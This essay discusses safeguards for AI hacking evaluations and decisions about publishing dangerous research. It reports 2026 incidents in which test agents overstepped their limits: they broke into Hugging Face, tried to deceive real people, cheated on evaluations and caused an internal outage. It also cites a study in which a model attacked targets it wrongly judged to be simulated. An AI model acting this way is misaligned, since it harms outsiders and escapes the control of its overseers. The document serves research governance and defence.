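Ethics boards rarely review studies without human participants, so the person who approves a hacking test may be the only one who considers outsiders. That person should ask the team who could be hurt if every barrier failed. The list might include the owner of a website with a similar name, volunteers who maintain a piece of software, and companies with exposed passwords. The company Irregular plans to check its fictional names again before each run, because people register new domains all the time.

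The approver should then ask which technical barrier protects each of those people. Instructions to the model are not enough. AISI had not told its agents how they could use the internet, and the instructions for Anthropic's models wrongly stated that they had no internet access. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November for leaders who authorise such tests, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. Barriers should also be independent of each other, as OpenAI concluded from its own incident.

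Sometimes the team can remove the danger altogether. AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, but a team with the same need could supply approved tools in advance. Irregular argues, however, that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may understate the threat. That is a reason to allow specific connections, and the team should be able to explain what each connection adds to the result.

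#### Who can stop it

Someone with the authority to end the test has to be available throughout, including nights and weekends. AISI's agents first went beyond their task on a Saturday, and staff found out the following Tuesday. The Australian guidance recommends rehearsing the emergency shutdown and giving agents only short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. An approver can ask when the team last tried the shutdown and how long it took.

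Protecting outsiders is harder when one organisation owns the model and another runs the test. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the developers and the evaluator, Irregular, were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. Each side could have assumed that the other was controlling internet access. Both organisations should sign a single document that states what the agent may access, who is monitoring it and who can stop the test. Irregular also usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations, which leaves little time to check the setup.

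#### Who hears about it, and how fast

Federally funded biologists in the United States must tell their institution and funder within 24 hours if their work may have become dangerous, but AI testers have been much slower to tell others. AISI informed OpenAI six days after its monitoring flagged the activity. Irregular told the developers about its faulty test in late July. Anthropic made a public disclosure on July 30, and OpenAI (2026) followed on August 4, but Google did not confirm its incidents until seven weeks after the warning. Outside researchers made OpenAI's May RubyGems incident public.

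Irregular delayed its report until its customers had made their statements. This was considerate to the customers, but other companies running similar tests had to wait for details that could have helped them. A contract can avoid this problem by letting the evaluator warn affected outsiders and other testers without the customer's permission. The evaluator should first tell the people whose systems an agent has entered, because they may still have something to repair.

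#### What would end the programme

AISI set conditions for restarting its tests, but in its August report it named no result that would make it permanently give up a kind of test. It also accepted that it had been too slow to reconsider a risk it had judged acceptable for earlier, weaker models. It had reason to reconsider that risk by July 21, four days before the trouble started, when it reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

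OpenAI had warnings as well. Its agents communicated with each other in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they caused an outage in an internal system. Neither event harmed outsiders. A rule to suspend testing whenever agents took an unexplained action beyond their task could have stopped the programme before they reached Hugging Face, if staff had recognised the earlier events as warnings.

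A plan should therefore treat near misses as grounds for stopping, rather than wait for harm. A series of runs without an incident is weak evidence of safety. If AISI repeated its 122 runs in the new environment without an incident, the true incident rate could still be about 2.5%, even assuming the runs were independent. In AISI's test they were not, because some agents used what others had left online.

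### How the companies responded

The companies also paused some of their work. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own hacking tests, and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks. The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026) reports that the pause in outside testing lasted roughly a month, about half as long as AISI's. Google's statement described changes to its partner's procedures, and press accounts of it mention no pause.

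OpenAI's plans address many of the questions an approver needs to ask. The company promised to review how it identifies high-risk tests by outside partners, agrees on their scope and decides on requests for internet access. It also promised to review its rules on monitoring, stopping and notification. According to its technical report, the safeguards on its released products would have recognised the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, so OpenAI had weaker protection against its own agents than against its customers' agents.

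A clear advantage of AISI's response is that it published its three conditions nearly two months before it resumed testing, so outsiders could compare them with what it later reported. But AISI cannot delay a model's release, so a company can start selling a model with fewer checks while AISI's tests are paused.

A company can avoid this by delaying the model too. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections. Dario Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. The release therefore depends on the state of the safeguards, though Anthropic alone decides what is satisfactory.

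### What the incidents show

Critics think the work is too dangerous as companies and institutes now run it. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that current safeguards against AI threats were "entirely inadequate". Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detecting incidents after the fact would not be enough. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* mentions calls for a federal investigation and an AI "kill switch", and accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of supporting global rules in words only while continuing development.

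A publicity stunt to show off powerful models seems unlikely, since Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and AISI has no model to sell. Some commentators suspected one, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. But good intentions give an approver little reassurance, because well-meaning teams ran all of these tests.

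The testers reply that they exposed a danger before it could appear in ordinary use. AISI says it exists to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour, and Irregular thinks the incidents show that rigorous testing is needed. But AISI was comparing two simulated networks, and it learned about the agents' behaviour from a security alert. Irregular also says its incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour. If so, the incident mostly shows that someone connected a test to the internet by mistake, and it is weak evidence for the value of testing.

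The developers disagree about how much the models were at fault. Google does not consider its case misalignment, meaning a model's failure to act as its developer intends. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that misaligned behaviour had driven it. Google's reading is plausible for a model that mistook a real company for a fictional one and then stopped. It would not explain AISI's incident, in which agents deliberately given internet access tried to deceive real people.

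The argument that the danger would have appeared in use anyway is stronger for agents that work inside AI companies with few restrictions than for models sold to customers. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, and customers cannot buy the models in the form it tested. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It offers developers advice on the problem but does not seek to impose requirements. Legal experts disagree about how far the European Commission's powers extend to testing.

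Later research weakens the case for exposing outsiders to these tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in a simulation and saw the same behaviour from Mythos 5, with similar results in models from other companies. A simulation could mislead evaluators if a model attacks because it knows the people are not real. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the grounds it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model appears to think it is in a simulation. AISI had already used simulations in September to test GPT-6 Astra, and found that it attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than OpenAI's earlier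 models.

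## Deciding what to publish and who gets access

A study that harmed nobody while it ran can still do harm through its results. When the study ends, the team has to decide what to do with the finding, method, code, data and any model it trained.

| Choice | When it works | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Defenders can act on the details quickly, or attackers already have them | Attackers use the details before anyone has a defence |
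| Withhold details | Defenders need only the general finding | The finding gives away the method, or others fill in the gaps |
| Tell affected parties first | Somebody specific can fix the problem | They do nothing, or nobody is responsible for it |
| Share with vetted users | Defenders need to use the model or data themselves | A vetted user leaks it, or the gatekeeper favours its own customers |
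| Keep it secret | The knowledge helps attackers far more than defenders, and few people could discover it | Nobody can check it, and whoever holds it keeps the advantage |

A team can publish some outputs of a project and withhold others, as OpenAI did when it published the scores from its malicious fine-tuning but withheld the fine-tuned weights. In the dispute over H5N1 bird flu research, biosecurity advisers similarly first wanted the finding published without the mutations.

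### Why researchers publish software flaws

Computer security has the most settled publication practices. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, gives the maker time to write a patch, and then publishes the finding. The prospect of publication gives the maker a reason to hurry.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why disclosing software flaws usually helps defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to.

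Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of discovering a flaw, and the maker needs two months to repair it. If the finder waits for the patch before publishing, there is about a 10% chance that an attacker finds the flaw first. If the finder publishes at once, every attacker knows about the flaw for the two months before it is fixed. If no patch is possible, then after a year of silence there is a 46% chance that an attacker has found the flaw anyway, and publishing would still reveal an unfixed flaw to everyone else.

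Locks are closer to the second case. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Blaze wrote that no simple remedy was completely effective short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Blaze had followed the computer security custom of publishing flaws, but fixing a flaw in locks means replacing them by hand.

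### What secrecy achieved in cryptography and nuclear physics

In the late 1970s, American academics made several advances in cryptography, a field until then largely confined to governments. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. An NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering association that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The talk was about public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

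The government could also use the law to restrict disclosure. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) recounts how the computer scientist George Davida received a letter that invoked a 1951 secrecy law and forbade him to disclose the principles of his invention to anyone except federal agents.

According to The Encryption Compendium, the NSA asked Congress for power to limit publication, did not get it, and turned to a voluntary system instead. From about 1981, researchers could send the agency their papers before publication, and it could request changes but not require them. Reviewers at such an agency may know of dangers that an author cannot see. But the NSA also had an interest in public encryption staying weak enough to break, which made it a poor judge of what the public should know. The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls,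 and the First Amendment* concluded that the voluntary system had failed.

A 1982 National Academy of Sciences review found that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American security. Later events support that view. Public-key cryptography now protects ordinary banking and web traffic, and if the NSA had suppressed it, defenders would have lost more than attackers.

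Nuclear secrecy has a stronger rationale. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, based on public sources and interviews. The government persuaded a federal judge to block it. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. The case and the dispute over encryption were part of a wider argument about secrecy, and a report by the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) covered invention secrecy, public cryptography and atomic data together.

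The injunction failed because an outsider could assemble the information without access to any secret. Nuclear secrecy can still be useful. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker, so publishing it would help only attackers. Someone who reads about a bomb still needs rare materials and a large organisation to build one, whereas someone who downloads the weights of a dangerous AI model needs only computers to use it.

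### Does publication help defenders in AI?

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers borrowed their arguments for openness from computer security without checking whether the same conditions hold in AI. They doubt that the conditions are the same, for three reasons.

Attackers using AI often exploit social habits instead of faulty code. Criminals once used AI-generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising colleagues by voice, which can't be patched and is too useful to give up.

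Detecting AI-generated content is a weaker defence than it sounds. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, partly so that others could learn to detect such text. When the team removed the articles its detector could recognise, the rest were harder to catch unless the detector was trained on many new examples. A propagandist with the detector could filter articles the same way. Even a good detector may be impractical. For example, detecting fake voices might require companies to monitor everybody's calls.

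The likely defenders also need published research less. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers and could often make a discovery themselves, while many attackers could not. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A new insight helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train a model themselves.

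One paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant share of cases. It considers only the effects on security, leaving out scientific progress and outsiders' ability to see what laboratories are doing, so a team could accept its argument and still decide to publish.

They are less convincing on how much a team should consider other researchers' work. They think a team should ignore the fact that someone else will soon publish the same result, and ask which decision it would want the whole field to adopt. This is a sensible answer to the excuse that somebody will do it anyway, which every team can use. But they would also disregard the existing literature, which goes too far, because withholding a paper that repeats an already published technique protects nobody.

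Some AI research also meets the conditions that favour disclosure. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can repair the model's safeguards for every user at once. A team that finds a way round those safeguards can therefore treat it like a software flaw, as AISI did with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent.

### Persuasion has no patch

Persuasion fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument well. The instruction to supply facts and evidence works because people respond to evidence. Nobody should want to train that response out of them, since it is also how they correct their mistakes. Some researchers propose warning the public instead, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that general suspicion is a burden and can make people distrust true information too.

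Publishing the conversations that researchers record raises a more serious problem than publishing the prompt. A public dataset would help small propaganda groups that could use these conversations but could not afford to collect them. A social media platform might use the same data to build a detector, but it could get the data privately.

The argument for withholding is weaker for findings than for tools. If companies know that the speed and length of replies affect persuasion, for example, they can change them, which is the closest equivalent to a software patch in this field. Voters and regulators also benefit from knowing how people may try to influence them, and lawmakers would struggle to restrict a technique they had never heard of. A team studying persuasion therefore has good reason to publish which techniques work, how well they work and how much they reduce accuracy, but much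 less reason to publish a model trained to persuade or the data needed to build one.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible English prose. It withheld the weights of the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. It then released bigger versions in stages, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term "responsible disclosure" came from computer security, where delaying publication of a flaw gives the software maker time to write a patch, but no software maker was writing one during the GPT-2 delay.

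Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that an attacker could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, compared the delay with practice in software security, telling Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers there often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected to the delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model in full, he argued that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. Grover's release was an attempt at compromise. Researchers who asked by email got the larger weights first, and the weights became public several months later.

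OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It is a little unfair to call the episode an overreaction, as people now often do because GPT-2 was weak by later standards. Nine months was a short time to wait out of caution about a new kind of tool, and outsiders could study the smaller versions in the meantime. But the replication showed that a delay achieves little when students can repeat the work, and a public alarm over a weak model makes the next alarm easier to dismiss.

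### Claude Mythos Preview and the vetted defenders

Anthropic had much better grounds for holding back a model in April 2026, because Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally.

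Anthropic decided separately what to publish about the flaws themselves. It released technical details of some that the software's maintainers had already patched. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once the document is public, anyone can check that the two match. The hash therefore proves that Anthropic had the document when it published the hash. Teams with other sensitive findings could use the same method to show later that they had not altered their results.

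According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. These findings are the strongest case for giving defenders a head start, because defenders can patch what they find. But checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck. A known but unfixed flaw still endangers users, so the number of repairs would measure success better than the number of discoveries.

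The restriction failed on the day of the announcement, when a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but each new partner or supplier adds more individuals who hold passwords.

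Selective access also gives the company power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos, and that the arrangement lets both companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell freely. A security firm without access may be unable to compete with one that has it. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work. The US government can also intervene, as it did when it issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though vetted users can now get a successor.

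Anthropic has steadily widened access to its models. In June it released Fable 5 to the public, with protections that passed some risky requests to a weaker model. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces access to the company's strongest model for vetted life scientists as well. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help volunteers who maintain free software.

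In June Anthropic expected the head start to be short because many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months, a period that has now begun. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, more than a programme with about 200 members could reach in time.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and nobody had deployed it. An Anthropic researcher working with Mythos Preview found a much faster attack. For the smallest version, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended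 security.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. On July 28, Anthropic published the full paper with working demonstration code. HAWK's candidacy ended the next day, according to the slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), and NIST records that the team withdrew it. The designers had known about the attack for weeks before they withdrew.

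Full publication was the right choice for HAWK because no user depended on it, the competition exists to find such weaknesses, and withdrawing it completely solved the problem. Secrecy probably wouldn't have lasted anyway. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later that week. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close.

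The demonstration code mattered because anyone could run it and see the attack work. On the same day, Anthropic published an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This second attack is too slow to run in practice, and two researchers had needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

An attack on a cipher already in use would be much harder to handle, and Anthropic leaves open what researchers should do about one. Replacing a cipher can take years, and some devices never get updates, so this would resemble Blaze's master keys more than an ordinary software flaw. Early warnings would also be riskier. Anthropic shared advance copies of its findings with the US government and industry partners. If the findings had concerned a cipher that other countries relied on, sharing them could have helped American intelligence agencies read those countries'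 messages. Researchers would need to agree beforehand on whom to tell first, and to include people whose only interest is in fixing the problem.

### What the makers of DualChem released

Publishing a benchmark also raises this problem, because a good test of dangerous knowledge contains some of that knowledge. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions that could serve either legitimate research or harm. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built it with advice from NIST and other government experts. Sehwag (2026) reports in *Introducing DualChem* that the best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Help from a model raised the scores of people with a bachelor's degree in chemistry from about 32% to about 48%. Models often answered questions even after identifying them as risky.

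Scale AI released a research paper, the results for more than 30 models, the areas of chemistry covered and a description of how experts wrote and reviewed the questions. In its announcement, the company did not include any of the questions or answers, or say whether outside researchers can obtain them.

Withholding DualChem's questions and expert answers keeps the answers from being used as a manual. It also keeps developers from training their models on the questions, which would make later scores meaningless. But without examples, readers cannot judge whether a model was wrong to answer. This matters because DualChem reports that models and experts disagree about how dangerous a question is, and readers have to assume that the experts are right. Scale AI could publish a few of the mildest questions and let independent chemists inspect the others in confidence.

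### A central body for reports of dangerous capabilities

Someone who discovers a dangerous ability in a model may not know whom to tell. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a clearing house within the US government, loosely modelled on the disclosure of software flaws.

1. A developer, government evaluator or independent researcher finds evidence of a dangerous capability and reports it to a coordinator. Some reports would be compulsory.
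2. The coordinator decides which reports deserve attention and passes them to "defenders", mainly working groups of government agencies, each with a lead agency for its kind of risk.
3. The defenders assess the danger and prepare a response before the capability becomes public.

A central coordinator could notice that three laboratories had independently seen the same ability, which none of them could know alone. It could also have passed on a warning about the faulty hacking tests of 2026 more quickly than the companies did. The system needs a clear definition of what to report, and many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions were too vague. If the definition is too broad, companies afraid of liability will overwhelm the coordinator with trivial reports.

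The proposal in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* relied partly on reporting duties in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to IAPS's summary, the proposal covers only American companies, law and government. A Chinese developer of open models would have no reason to report to Washington, and an American one might object to telling officials early about its models' most powerful abilities.

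O'Brien and colleagues include persuasion among the capabilities that a future definition should cover. A report of a hacking ability can go to an agency that protects power stations, but no agency is responsible for protecting people's opinions, and few citizens would want one. A government that received an early private report of an exceptionally persuasive technique would also be among the organisations best placed to use it. For persuasion, the coordinator would therefore need to be independent of ministers and publish the general finding promptly.

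### Access that depends on who is asking

Many requests to a chatbot are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. An attacker can also split a forbidden request into several innocent-looking ones. Wybitul proposes a system that classifies each answer by subject and risk, then checks whether the user has the right credentials. Basic biology would be open to all, some laboratory protocols would require proof of identity, and the riskiest answers would require a biosafety certificate.

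An identity check costs less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. If a company asks for credentials only where it now refuses to answer, legitimate users are no worse off, because those who don't provide credentials get the same refusal as before.

One drawback is that the company would hold a record linking named people to sensitive questions, which a government might demand or a thief might steal. Researchers in countries without recognised certificates could also lose access, so Wybitul suggests manual approval for them. And a certificate shows only that someone has had training, so it can't establish what they intend to do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also recommends basing access on verified users and purposes, and limiting the release of exceptionally dangerous procedures,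 but warns that people can get round access controls and that human review can become perfunctory. The Mythos leak supports the first warning.

The same idea could govern research outputs. A persuasion team could deposit its conversations with an archive that checks applicants, records who downloads what and requires them to keep the data secure. But persuasion research has no equivalent of biology's certificates for handling dangerous material. An identity check would not separate good uses from bad, because campaigns, charities and advertisers could all pass it. The archive would have to judge each project, for instance by accepting a team that wants to build a detector and refusing one that wants to improve its fundraising.

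### What secrecy costs

Keeping a result secret prevents the criticism that catches mistakes. Without a review like METR's of the gpt-oss tests, a company may rely on a flawed result and release a dangerous model or withhold a harmless one. Secrecy may also lead a second team to repeat an experiment it does not know about, which wastes effort and creates the same risk of escape or theft.

Withholding a model does not stop the people who already have it from using it in their products, research or political work. Their advantage over others is most troubling in persuasion, because a company or government could secretly train an unusually persuasive model and use it on the public without anyone knowing what to look for.

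A team that has to keep something secret can limit the drawbacks of secrecy. It can disclose that the study took place and what it concluded, let reviewers it does not pay examine the full record, and publish a hash of that record so that nobody can change it unnoticed. It can also set a date on which the secrecy ends unless someone outside the team agrees to extend it. Details about a flaw may be safe to publish once a patch is in use, and details about a model's abilities may be safe to publish once equally capable models are freely available.
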